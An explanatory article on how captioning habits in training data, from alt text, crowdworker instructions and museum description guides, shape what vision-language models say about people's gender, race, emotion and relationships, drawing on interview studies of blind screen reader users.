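# How human captioning habits shape what vision-language models say about people

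## How does a model learn a way of describing people?

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and can describe images, match them with sentences or answer questions about them. Companies use these models to index pictures for search and to run virtual assistants. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) say in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* that the application researchers mention most often is describing images for blind and low-vision users.

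Describing a person involves choices that describing a teapot does not, such as whether to mention skin colour, whether to write "woman" or "person", and whether to guess at a mood. A model's output reflects such choices too. Its default is what it writes about a person when the user has neither asked for nor ruled out any particular kind of detail. Models acquire their defaults in training, and much of the training material is a caption corpus, a large collection of images with accompanying text. Many of the images show people, and the text reflects the habits of whoever wrote it.

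### Six statements about one photograph

In a hypothetical photograph of a railway platform, a person with short grey hair and a green raincoat crouches beside a small child and holds out a paper cup. Someone captioning the photograph could write any of the following about the adult.

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence it needs beyond the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Visible appearance | "A person with short grey hair and a green raincoat is crouching." | None, if the image is clear |
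| Social category | "She is a white woman." | The person's own account of her race and gender |
| Name | "This is Ruth Amsel." | A trustworthy caption, or a record that connects the name with this face or occasion |
| Emotion | "She is worried." | Her own report, or knowledge of what happened before and after |
| Intent | "She wants to calm the child before the train comes." | Her own report, or sight of what she did next |
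| Relation or occupation | "She is the child's grandmother." | Word from the family; for a job, an employer or a document |

The first statement uses appearance language, words for what a viewer can see. The second uses identity language, which places a person in a social category. A statement that goes beyond what the image shows is an unwarranted inference, even if it is true. Ruth Amsel may well be the grandmother, but someone who described her from the photograph alone was guessing.

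People readily make such guesses. According to *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), some Dutch, some German and some English-speaking crowdworkers suggested that a woman photographed with an infant was the grandmother. People also mention a wide range of attributes. In *Talking about other people* (2018), Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen drew up a taxonomy of the labels that crowdworkers apply to strangers in photographs, which range from hair colour to being unemployed.

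The rows are not sharply separated. A smile is part of appearance and happiness is not, but a broad smile is some evidence of happiness, just as a uniform is some evidence of a job. Social categories are even harder to place. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), researchers paid crowdworkers to label 28,315 people in photographs. Three workers judged each person, choosing one of six skin tones and one of two genders, with "unsure" as an option. Such labels record perceived gender and race, which may differ from how the person identifies.

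Even the first row involves a decision, because no description includes everything. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), a study of Facebook's automatic image descriptions, gives the example of a blind reader who may infer one gender from "person" and "long hair", but another from "person", "long hair" and "guitar". Each word is accurate, but the selection still steers the reader towards a gender that the describer never mentioned.

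### Who writes the captions

Human captions come from three main sources, whose writers had different readers in mind. One is alt text, a description that a web page's author attaches to an image so that a screen reader can read it aloud to people who cannot see the picture. Another is crowdsourced captions, which researchers buy from workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk to train and score captioning systems. COCO and Flickr30K are the best-known collections. These workers had little idea of who their readers would be because, as *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) points out, the task did not specify what anyone would use the descriptions for.

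Scraped captions are text that a program collects from the web along with the images, as in LAION, a corpus of billions of image-text pairs. Much of this text is alt text, so the first and third sources overlap. Scraping removes the setting in which the text was written. A newspaper's picture desk wrote for readers of the article and a shop wrote for customers, while the collector wanted quantity. If the platform photograph had appeared in a local paper, its caption might have been "Ruth Amsel with her grandson Leo at the reopened station". That caption would be well founded because the reporter asked who they were, but a model trained on it gets only the photograph and the sentence, with no record of how the reporter knew.

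### Learning to match images and captions

Models learn from captions in two main ways. The first is contrastive training, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used for OpenAI's model CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. One network, the image encoder, turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers, and another network does the same for each caption. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of a true pair point in nearly the same direction while those of mismatched pairs point apart.

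Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In slightly simpler notation it reads:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\tau}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}}}, \qquad L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}, \qquad L = \frac{L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}}{2}$$

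Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $a_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $b_j$ is the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1. Their product $a_i \cdot b_j$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the model also learns. It controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At CLIP's starting value of 0.07, a caption that is 0.1 more similar to the image than another gets about four times the probability. The number $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$ out of all $N$ captions, and its negative logarithm is a penalty that shrinks to zero as $p_i$ approaches 1. $L_{\text{image}}$ averages this penalty over all images. $L_{\text{text}}$ is the same calculation with images and captions swapped.

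The loss treats a caption as a whole, so it doesn't separate words that describe the pixels from words that came from a reporter's notes. If "grandmother" appears in enough captions of images with grey hair and small children, placing such images near that word lowers the loss, whether or not anyone in them is a grandmother.

CLIP scores how well a text and an image match but doesn't generate text. It influences descriptions indirectly, because developers reuse its image encoder in models that do generate text. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, uses CLIP's encoder unchanged. The encoder may carry social associations into these models. Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared many encoders of the CLIP type and found that the training dataset was the strongest predictor of social bias in the encoders'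 vectors, while the design of the network hardly mattered. This finding is a correlation across models and concerns only the vectors, so it doesn't show how much of the bias reaches written descriptions.

### Learning to write the next word

The second way is caption generation. A model that writes needs a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a connector that passes the image vectors to it. In a common design the vectors simply stand at the head of the prompt, as if they were extra words. The model then assigns a probability to a caption by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the result:

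$$P(\text{caption} \mid V) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid V, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}), \qquad L_{\text{caption}} = -\log P(\text{caption} \mid V)$$

In these formulas, $w_k$ is the $k$-th of the $n$ tokens in the human caption, $w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}$ are the tokens before it, and $V$ is the sequence of image vectors. The goal is for the model to give each next word of the human's caption as high a probability as possible, given the picture and the words so far.

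Suppose a corpus holds 100 captions for scenes that the model cannot tell apart from the one on the platform. After the opening "A", 60 continue with "grandmother" and 40 with "woman". If the model gives "grandmother" the probability $q$ and "woman" the remainder, its total loss at this word is $-60\log q - 40\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.6$. Training thus pushes the model towards using each word as often as the describers did, whether or not the women in the scenes are grandmothers.

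Many systems then output the most probable word at every step, a method called greedy decoding. As a result, a habit shared by 60 percent of describers appears in 100 percent of the model's captions. Wang and colleagues note that systems that maximise likelihood in this way produce less varied captions than humans do, so one generic sentence such as "A person playing tennis" may be used for many different photographs. Omissions carry over in the same way. If describers mention race for some groups but not for the group they treat as normal, a practice called marking, the model learns when to omit it.

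### The stages before and after

Caption training is one part of a longer process. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) divides the usual process into four phases. Pretraining uses image-text data to join an existing language model to an existing image encoder. Instruction tuning then teaches the combined model to perform tasks on request, and preference optimisation shifts its answers towards those people prefer. The last phase, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems, and has the least to do with describing people.

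The language model learns ways of describing people from text before it is trained on any images. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the larger of two models was trained on 27 trillion tokens of text alone, then on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and sound together. During the text-only stage, it could have learned whatever assumptions about nurses or grandmothers appear in books and web pages.

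The captions used in training come from a mix of sources. *Qwen-VL* (2023) describes an early example from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose developers combined LAION, COCO and several other corpora and kept 1.4 billion image-text pairs after cleaning. In this first stage of training, they updated only the image encoder and the connector, so the captions could not yet change the language model itself. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a model first rewrites the web captions into fuller ones. Developers call these synthetic captions, and they also reflect the habits of the model that rewrote them.

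Instruction tuning uses the same next-word loss. In the form given in the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for reading documents, the model predicts each token $y_t$ of a target answer from the image $I$, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ and an instruction $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\mathbb{E}_{(I,c,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I, c)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples. The instruction might be "Describe this image", and the people or models that write the target answers then provide new examples of how to describe a person. This set of instructions and answers can be much smaller than the caption corpus and still matter a great deal, because it resembles what users later ask. Qwen3-VL's set had about 1.2 million examples.

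Preference optimisation trains a model using judgements of whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the vision-language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) criticises one popular family of these methods for usually applying the reward to the entire response, although only a few words of it may be false. A judge who prefers a paragraph about "a loving grandmother" because it is warm and fluent also rewards the guess that she is one.

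This stage can change what a description includes. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) compared one LLaVA model with four versions that other researchers had tuned on preferences to mention fewer absent objects. The original named an average of 3.2 kinds of object per caption, while the tuned versions named 2.1 to 2.8 in captions of about the same length. All five had the same pretraining captions, so the difference came from the later tuning. Lee counted objects and did not examine statements about people, but there is little reason to think that mentions of hair or skin colour would be exempt.

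Later training may also hide an earlier habit without removing it. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) gave four models more than 800 images of workers whose gender was impossible to see. When the prompt asked what the person was doing, three of the models wrote "person" or something equally neutral nearly every time. When the prompt demanded a guess, male or female, all four chose male for 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers, an occupation that is 92 percent female in the United States. These guesses show that a model with a neutral default can still have a strong gender association, though they are not defaults themselves, since the user asked for a gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the neutral wording to alignment training, the later tuning that discourages biased output. That is plausible,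 but they tested only finished models, and confirming it would require comparing models before and after that training.

Even after training ends, the prompt can change how a model describes people. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) describes tests on six models in which the prompt included a few captioned sample images. Samples about one gender shifted the models' captions towards that gender and made them less accurate on the other. The effect did not appear when the models answered questions about an image.

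## What do alt-text guides and blind readers ask for?

Alt text is the one source of human captions whose writers should have a blind reader in mind. The main standard for it is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes for anyone who builds a website. According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, images need a "text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose", with a few listed exceptions. The DAISY Consortium's *Non-text Content*, a reference page for publishers, gives the same wording for WCAG 2.0 and later versions.

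W3C's *Images Tutorial* sorts images by their purpose on the page. A purely decorative image gets an empty description, which a screen reader skips. A printer icon that works as a button gets the name of the action, and a photograph that carries information gets a short phrase giving the essential information. The page's author has to judge which case applies. A bird's exact appearance may matter little on a website about parks but a good deal on one about birds. Another W3C page, quoted in Conffab's *Informative Images* (2024), adds that the text for an informative image "typically isn't a literal description".

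The photograph of the person in the green raincoat can therefore have several correct descriptions. On a page of ticket prices it is decoration and needs no description. A shop selling the coat might write "Green raincoat with deep pockets", and the local paper "Ruth Amsel with her grandson Leo at the reopened station". All three choices comply with WCAG, and none mentions skin colour. A caption corpus scraped from these pages would contain the same photograph with two unrelated captions and one blank.

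Neither the criterion nor the tutorial's overview covers when to mention a person's race, gender or disability. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), an interview study with screen reader users, points to the same gap. Best practice is to give the most important information in an image, but the describer who decides whether someone's appearance is important has often never used a screen reader.

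### Rules from two museums

Some museums have written the rules that WCAG lacks. The Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago launched a website in November 2015 and committed to describing every image on it. *Using Coyote to Describe the World*, by Bahram, Chun and Lavatelli, presents Coyote, the software used to divide up the writing. Many of the writers were volunteers, and sometimes several of them described the same image. MCA Chicago's *Reading Images a New Layer* notes that their versions differed enough to show how subjective the task is.

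Sina Bahram, the accessibility consultant whose company worked on Coyote, also wrote *On Striving for Digital Inclusion* with Anna Chiaretta Lavatelli. It is a guide for Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* reproduces the Chicago rules next to this guide.

| Subject | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible, or one of the five emoji skin tones | "Light-skinned" or "dark-skinned" when clearly visible and important to the content |
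| Race and ethnicity | "Black" or "white" where skin tone is obvious; "Asian", "African" or "Latinx" where "known and verified" | "Black", "Latino", "Asian" and similar terms where "obvious and known" |
| Gender | Where "clearly performed and/or verifiable"; otherwise "person" and "they" | Where the content requires it and gender is "clearly evident and verifiable"; otherwise "person" |
| Age | Terms from "baby" to "older person", with no condition | Nearly the same terms, with no condition |
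| Disability | Mention noticeable physical disabilities | No rule |
| Names | Name a recognisable person and describe them as well; naming a private individual may be inappropriate | Name clearly recognisable figures |

To state someone's gender, a describer in Chicago needs both visible evidence and some way of checking it. Cooper Hewitt's rule joins the two conditions with "or", so either is enough. A describer there may write "woman" about someone whose gender nobody can confirm, provided that the person clearly performs it. The guide's example is a 1967 drawing of a convertible, in which a man at the wheel looks at a woman in a red bikini. According to the note, gender is clearly performed here and matters to the content. In a photograph of two visitors at an installation, one wears a halter top and the other pushes back long hair, but the guide uses "people" for both because nobody knows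 how they identify.

It is hard to see a firm line between the bikini and the halter top. One difference is that a drawn figure has no identity to get wrong, but that doesn't explain the other examples, such as the unnamed saxophonist in a pinstripe suit who is described as "a man". A human trainee could read the cautious rule and discount the examples, but a model trained on captions would have only the examples and would learn to write "man" and "woman" most of the time.

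On race, the Chicago condition is stricter too. "Obvious and known" requires that somebody has found out the person's race. Cooper Hewitt requires this for "Asian" or "Latinx" but lets a describer write "black" or "white" based on skin tone alone. Those words also name races, which skin tone doesn't always indicate. Four of the 17 people of colour whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed could pass as white, so a describer who followed Cooper Hewitt's rule might call them white in good faith.

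Whether a description mentions skin tone can also depend on its length. Cooper Hewitt asks for two texts per image, an alt text of about fifteen words and a long description that can run to several paragraphs. The long description of the saxophonist begins with "a medium-dark skinned man", while the alt text is "A man plays a tenor saxophone". For a light-skinned man in a wallpapered room and a fair-skinned woman in a hammock, too, both texts give gender but only the long one gives skin tone. One of the few exceptions is a portrait of Michelle Obama, for which the guide offers two alt texts, one with her skin tone and one without. Anyone who collects only alt text from a site that follows this practice will therefore find many mentions of gender and very few of skin tone, although the museum's policy favours describing both.

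### Sharing what is visible without guessing

Both museums want describers to report what they see without adding guesses. These aims conflict surprisingly often. Bahram and Lavatelli's general rule is "if you are able to see something it should be shared", and they blame "political correctness" for descriptions that omit visible facts. Yet their rule on gender begins by forbidding assumptions, and sighted people make assumptions about gender as soon as they look at a photograph.

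*Erasure or over-exposure?* (Fryer, 2023) uses audio description, the spoken account of a performance for people who cannot see it, to show why leaving out details about people is a problem. Fryer argues that audiences need to tell characters apart to engage with the work, which sighted people can do by looking. But describers who want to distinguish characters in a few words tend to rely on the sensitive subjects of race, age, body shape, gender and disability.

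Bahram's solution is to separate seeing from inferring. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* quotes him as saying that his describers mention skin colour but not ethnicity because "one can be seen, and the other one is inferred". A wheelchair is visible too, but Bahram would not mention it every time, because he is not necessarily interested in identifying a disability and the wheelchair may be critical in one context and irrelevant in another. He does object to leaving it out because the subject is difficult, which he calls "implicit censorship". Cooper Hewitt's own example, a description of a playground picture, mentions two children's wheelchairs without using the word "disabled".

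So the separation limits what a describer may say but gives little help in choosing among the permitted facts, and fifteen words leave room for only two or three facts about a person. Other guides differ from Cooper Hewitt's on which facts to include. Getty's *Alt Text* tells writers to leave out skin tone and race unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason to mention them. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, recommends the BBC News rule of mentioning race or ethnicity only when it is relevant.

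What counts as relevant depends on what the describer takes for granted. A describer who thinks of white people as the normal case will tend to find race relevant in a picture of a Black doctor but not in a picture of a white one. The resulting captions are an instance of marking, even though the describer followed the relevance rule. *How to write an image description*, a Prototypr article for designers, addresses this by adding two conditions. The describer must know the person's identity from that person, and must be consistent, stating everyone's race and not only that of people of colour.

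Cooper Hewitt's long descriptions come close to this kind of consistency, since they call some people light-skinned and others medium-dark skinned. But they sometimes lapse, as in the description of the playground picture, where four children are "blonde" and the child facing them has "darker skin", a comparison that makes the blonde children the standard.

The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* describe one portrait in two ways, depending on what the writer knows about the sitter. When Nell has supplied the terms herself, she is "a white woman with short black hair". For a writer who doesn't know who she is, the alternative description starts from her light skin. As with the newspaper caption, the writer's knowledge is lost in training, so a model may learn to write "a white woman" about strangers who resemble Nell.

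### Readers have purposes of their own

W3C leaves it to the page's author to decide what an image is for, but blind readers often want to use it for something else. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 people in the United States who were blind or had low vision. The title comes from a participant's complaint about the tags Facebook generated for photographs. The researchers asked about seven settings: news, social networks, shopping, employers' websites, dating, office documents and electronic publications. Participants also opened several sites or apps on their own phones and discussed the images they found there.

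For each setting, Stangl and colleagues recorded every kind of detail that at least one participant wanted, so the results show the range of wishes but not how common each was. Somebody wanted to know people's gender in five of the seven settings, and the same was true of race or diversity. Names and facial expressions came up in four settings. Hair colour, eye colour and tattoos came up in only one.

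Participants' reasons are more informative than the counts. One participant wanted news descriptions to include race so that readers could hold the press to account for racial profiling. Another wanted to know whether the board members pictured on an employer's website were "a bunch of white guys". A company presumably publishes such a photograph to introduce its leadership, and the alt text "Our board of directors" would serve that purpose. But a sighted job applicant can answer the participant's question by looking at the photograph, while a blind applicant can answer it only if the describer anticipated it. Alt text can therefore serve its author's purpose without giving blind readers equal access.

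The details readers wanted varied with the setting. On shopping sites they wanted to know the clothing model's body shape, because it helped them judge how a garment would fit. On social networks they wanted facial expressions described in more detail than most guides would allow. One participant asked whether a friend was smiling or smirking, and whether the look was mischievous. Another wanted to know if the staff on an employer's website looked miserable. Answering these questions means interpreting emotion, and a face is much weaker evidence of emotion than of smiling. Readers wanted the most details on dating sites: hair, body type, weight, skin tone, tattoos and how well kept the person looked. But no participant had ever visited a dating site, so those answers are guesses about what they would want.

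Stangl and colleagues also found that participants disagreed about describing race. Some thought it necessary when the picture accompanied a story about social justice or culture. Others always wanted it, reasoning that a sighted person would have the information. A third view was that only the person in the picture can say what their race is. No single default satisfies all three views, because mentioning race only for certain topics disappoints readers who always want it, while always mentioning it leads to guesses that others reject.

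Participants also differed about how much detail they wanted. One had loved detail when she was younger but no longer had time for it, while another would "rather be on sensory overload". Many of these differences would matter less if readers could ask for more. Some participants said they would like descriptions on demand, which a vision-language model that answers questions can provide. The default description still matters, because a reader won't know to ask what kind of wheelchair a person is using if the description didn't mention one.

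### What screen reader users write about themselves

Unlike Stangl and colleagues, Bennett and colleagues specifically recruited people of colour and people who were not cisgender, because describers and classifiers most often get these groups wrong. They interviewed 25 screen reader users for 60 to 90 minutes each. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, eleven were non-binary, transgender or otherwise not cisgender, and three belonged to both groups. Fourteen were totally blind, and seventeen had visual memories of what people look like.

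Nineteen of the 25 participants knew of times when others had misrepresented them, and thirteen said this had affected them badly. Nine of the eleven non-binary and transgender participants reported significant harm, compared with only four of the seventeen people of colour. Some of the mistakes came from other blind people. Sophie, who is Indian, said blind acquaintances assumed she was white because of how she talked. Aqua, who had worked hard to teach people to write image descriptions, found that some of them used the descriptions to misgender Aqua.

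Twenty-two participants posted photographs at least once a month, and 21 of them added descriptions. By comparison, Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.1 percent of Twitter images had descriptions in 2019. The interviewers recruited participants through leaders of activist groups, which explains the high rate and means that they had thought about description more than most blind people have.

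When writing about themselves, 20 of these 21 people regularly described what they were doing, and 20 described what they were wearing. Seventeen mentioned a white cane, a guide dog or another access technology, sixteen the background, and fourteen accessories such as jewellery or glasses. Only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, and they did so only every few pictures. The usual reason for leaving these out was that the readers were friends who already knew what the writer looked like.

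Of the nineteen who left out their appearance, eleven said they would consider including it in a public post, and sixteen would consider it if they were speaking about race, gender or disability. Three others didn't describe their appearance on social media but did so aloud before giving talks at disability events. These three and the three who described themselves online saw such descriptions as basic access. They also wanted to counter the assumption, which they met constantly, that a person is white, cisgender and nondisabled unless someone says otherwise.

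This is a reason not to assume that people who leave a detail out of a caption prefer descriptions without it. A blind woman may leave her race out of a description of her own photograph because her friends already know it. Without that context, her caption looks like evidence that race doesn't belong in descriptions.

### When they want to know what others look like

Participants wanted to know about other people's appearance much more often than they described their own. Eleven often wondered about it, and ten of them felt embarrassed to ask. Bennett and colleagues identify four situations where this information was especially important.

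Nineteen participants raised conversations about identity, making this the most common situation. Sighted people use profile pictures to judge who is speaking from experience. Blue, a Black deafblind man, argued online with an activist who told him he was behaving like a typical man towards a woman. He had not known she was a woman. A sighted friend told Jay about a post containing a word that is acceptable only from members of a particular group. The friend concluded that the writer, a person of colour, could use it. Without knowing the writer was a person of colour, Jay would probably have challenged anyone who wrote the word. Several participants read these discussions without joining in, to avoid such mistakes.

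Twelve or thirteen participants (the paper gives both figures) wanted to "read a room", that is, to work out who else was present and how openly they could talk. Sophie learned only from a passing remark that a colleague was Black, and regretted that they had not talked about race and pay sooner. Kai, who had no way of finding the other people of colour in a large training group, was invited to their smaller group after they saw the picture she had posted to introduce herself.

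About as many wanted to know who appears in films, advertisements and product pictures. Sasqya, who has wavy, frizzy hair, wanted to know about the model's hair because she didn't trust products meant for other hair types. Hoang listened to films with audio description before showing them to his children, so that he could discuss how the films portrayed race and disability. Ten participants looked for particular perspectives. Kai searched blogs and websites at length to find out that a business owner was a Black woman, which a photograph would have suggested to a sighted customer immediately.

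Without descriptions, people formed impressions of others from voices, accents and turns of phrase. They knew they were relying on stereotypes, sometimes the same ones that others applied to them. If a policy leaves out race and gender, readers will therefore still form an impression, but they may base it on worse evidence.

Yet several participants did not want appearance in every description. A text that always opens with skin tone draws the reader's attention there each time, whereas a sighted viewer may notice a face first in one picture and a bracelet in the next. Sophie worried that the describer's emphasis "might bias people who are reading it" and leave them with a different impression than they would have got from looking. Marvelette feared that constant mentions of race, gender and disability would encourage prejudice among blind readers, although she didn't think anyone should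 keep the information from them. Yvonne saw a risk for the people in the pictures. If people are expected to describe their own appearance, the pressure to disclose falls hardest on minorities, who did not create the prejudice that makes the disclosure useful.

### Appearance language and its critics

Everyone wanted describers who knew them to use the terms they used for themselves and, if unsure, to ask or check a reliable source, such as a social media profile that stated their gender. If a describer could not find out, 24 of the 25 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels: an approximate skin tone and the hairstyle instead of a race, clothes and accessories instead of a gender, and a cane or wheelchair instead of a disability.

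Bennett and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a person walking down a street with a cane. The description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person" if the describer knows how the person identifies, or "a person with darker skin" if not. For readers who know the person well, "Leila" may be enough. The choice depends on what the describer knows and who is reading, which the photograph doesn't show.

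Participants agreed less than the figure of 24 suggests. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly instead of calling them a "person", because being recognised mattered to them. Some people of colour thought that "light" and "dark" encourage colourism, or prejudice based on shade of skin. Hoang found skin tone useful but vague, and asked what "medium" could mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Marvelette told blind people that she was Latina and had "caramel" skin, because "brown" covers too many shades.

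Two of the 25 participants objected to the principle itself. They argued that sighted describers do form a view of a person's race or gender, so a describer who writes only "long hair" and "skirt" withholds information that sighted people have, and should instead say what they assumed. This argument deserves more weight than its two supporters would suggest, because it follows from the demand for equal access that nearly everyone in the study shared. Its weakness is the assumption that one describer's impression is what sighted people in general see. Another onlooker might have formed a different impression, and the person in the picture could reject both. Writing "appears to be a woman" would at least show that the describer is guessing, although it would still misgender some people.

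### Descriptions by machines, and errors the reader cannot see

By the same 24-to-1 majority, participants thought that descriptions written by AI would be more respectful if they used appearance language. Twenty-four also said that people must be able to control how a system describes them and to opt in or out of having it analyse their pictures. A developer can make a model use appearance language, but giving people control requires a way for the person in the picture to tell the system what they want, which a model given a stranger's photograph does not have. As a partial remedy, some participants suggested that a social network take pronouns from a person's profile and put them in the description.

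These opinions were about systems that hardly existed, since to the researchers' knowledge most automatic descriptions in 2021 did not mention race, gender or disability. The main exception was Seeing AI, a phone app that guessed age and gender. Participants used it partly for fun. Kimsan let her child and friends try it to hear it guess their ages. The app described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, sometimes as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man, which Creo found both funny and frustrating. Other participants were hurt by such guesses.

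Most participants were excited at first about AI that described people's appearance. The interviewers then asked them to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation. Fifteen had already raised AI bias themselves, and the interviewers introduced it to the rest. After this discussion, six people still favoured release, nine thought it should wait until the problems had been dealt with, and ten doubted that AI should describe appearance at all. The order of the questions may have made the answers more cautious, but it also meant that everyone considered the same risks. Parker, who favoured release, preferred some description to none, even if it got some identities wrong.

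The strongest argument on the other side is that a blind reader may have nothing to check a caption against. A sighted user who reads "a man in a hat" under a picture of a woman can see the mistake, but a screen reader user has only the caption. Sincere pointed out that a false description becomes the reader's first image of the picture, which the reader has to unlearn even after a sighted person corrects it. Participants also feared that biased descriptions would spread prejudice among blind people, who would have little reason to check them.

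Most participants said they didn't trust automatic descriptions and would ask a human about any image that mattered. But Bennett and colleagues note earlier research in which screen reader users trusted such descriptions more than they should have. Both may be true, since a person can distrust a technology in general and still believe a particular sentence that sounds plausible. Warnings are an imperfect remedy. When Facebook tried giving a level of certainty with each tag, users found it cumbersome and hard to interpret, according to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*.

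The tags and guesses of that period were often crude enough to make people suspicious. Current vision-language models write fluent paragraphs, in which a wrong gender or an invented relationship reads as smoothly as a plain detail like the colour of a coat. That could make errors harder to notice, but interviews from 2020 and 2021 cannot show whether it has.

Checking also takes effort. Participants who wanted to know more about an undescribed picture could read the comments (eight did), ask the person who posted it (eight), run it through an AI service (six), ask someone they knew (five) or call on a human volunteer or paid interpreter (two). All of these take time, and some create a sense of obligation, so 24 of the 25 participants frequently ignored such pictures. *Modeling Accessibility*, a 2025 study by Mack, Martinez and colleagues based on interviews with 25 people who had a wide range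 of disabilities, describes how people choose among the tools they have by comparing the consequences, and how their identities, circumstances and priorities affect the choice. This fits what Bennett's participants reported, although the study was not about image description. Kimsan could laugh at a wrong guess from Seeing AI, while Tracey, who is trans, expected regular misgendering by AI and would hate having to correct the description of every new photograph.

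## What were crowdworkers told, and what did they write?

A describer at Cooper Hewitt has a guide with rules and worked examples. The crowdworkers who captioned the best-known training collections had a few lines of instructions beside a text box. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, list the seven that COCO's workers received:

1. Describe all the important parts of the scene.
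2. Do not start with "There is".
3. Do not describe unimportant details.
4. Do not describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future.
5. Do not describe what a person might say.
6. Do not give people proper names.
7. Write at least eight words.

Workers wrote more than a million captions under these rules, usually five per photograph. The sixth rule keeps "Ruth Amsel" out of COCO, and the fourth and fifth prevent some storytelling. But none of the seven covers gender, race, emotion, occupation or relationship. A worker looking at the railway platform could write either "A worried grandmother gives her grandson a warm drink" or "A person in a green raincoat crouches beside a child" without breaking a rule. The choice depends on what the worker considers important, which the instructions don't define.

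People tend to see what they recognise as important. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* gives the example of a man in the hat and jersey of the Denver Broncos, an American football team. Two of the five American workers identified the team, and three wrote that he was "tailgating", or picnicking in a stadium car park. The Dutch and German workers mentioned neither detail.

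### Photographs without context

Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier made Flickr8K, an earlier collection of 8,092 photographs. In *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (2013), they wanted captions that identify what is in the picture in generic terms. Except for famous people and landmarks, they preferred "a woman" or "a skateboarder" to a name. They thought captions from news sites and photo-sharing pages were mostly unsuitable, because people write them for readers who can see the picture, so they add information it doesn't show.

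Hodosh and colleagues' solution was to show workers each photograph without saying where it came from. They concluded that the resulting captions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone". Flickr30K, a larger collection of more than 30,000 photographs that includes Flickr8K, used the same method. The reasoning is sound for names and places, which workers usually can't supply without context, but a worker who lacks a fact may guess it.

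The Flickr instructions did warn against guessing. Before starting, workers in the United States took a test in spelling, grammar and judging descriptions, which included the rule that a good description makes no "unfounded assumptions about what is occurring in the image". The task page also gave an example of a bad caption, which said that a dog was angry because it was hungry.

The test's warnings about feelings all concern animals. The wrong answers include an unhappy dog and a sleepy cat who poses for a photograph. For pictures of people, the wrong answers are mostly first-person jokes, such as a rider greeting everybody and announcing a long ride. The right answers mention "a man in a hat" and "two smiling guys". A worker could learn from these answers that gender and smiles belong in a caption, but would learn nothing about guessing someone's job, family or ethnicity.

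Hodosh and colleagues also wrote instructions for the people who scored captions, which treat gender as a visual fact. Calling a male guitarist "a woman" counts as a moderate error. The instructions list "couple" and "two people" among the good descriptions of a man and a woman walking a dog. "Couple" can just mean two, but many readers would assume the pair are romantically involved.

### Captions written for blind readers

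Unlike the other two collections, VizWiz-Captions asked crowdworkers to write for a specific reader, someone who is blind. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with a phone app to get help from sighted strangers. They kept the usual design, including the eight-word minimum and the ban on speculating about the past and future. They also extended the ban on imagined speech to what people might be thinking, which is the closest any of these instructions come to a rule on emotion.

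The instructions asked workers to describe everything that might be "important to a person who is blind". *I Hope This Is Helpful* (Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann, 2020) reports that they also suggested imagining a phone call to a friend. The captions averaged 13.0 words, compared with 11.3 for COCO's.

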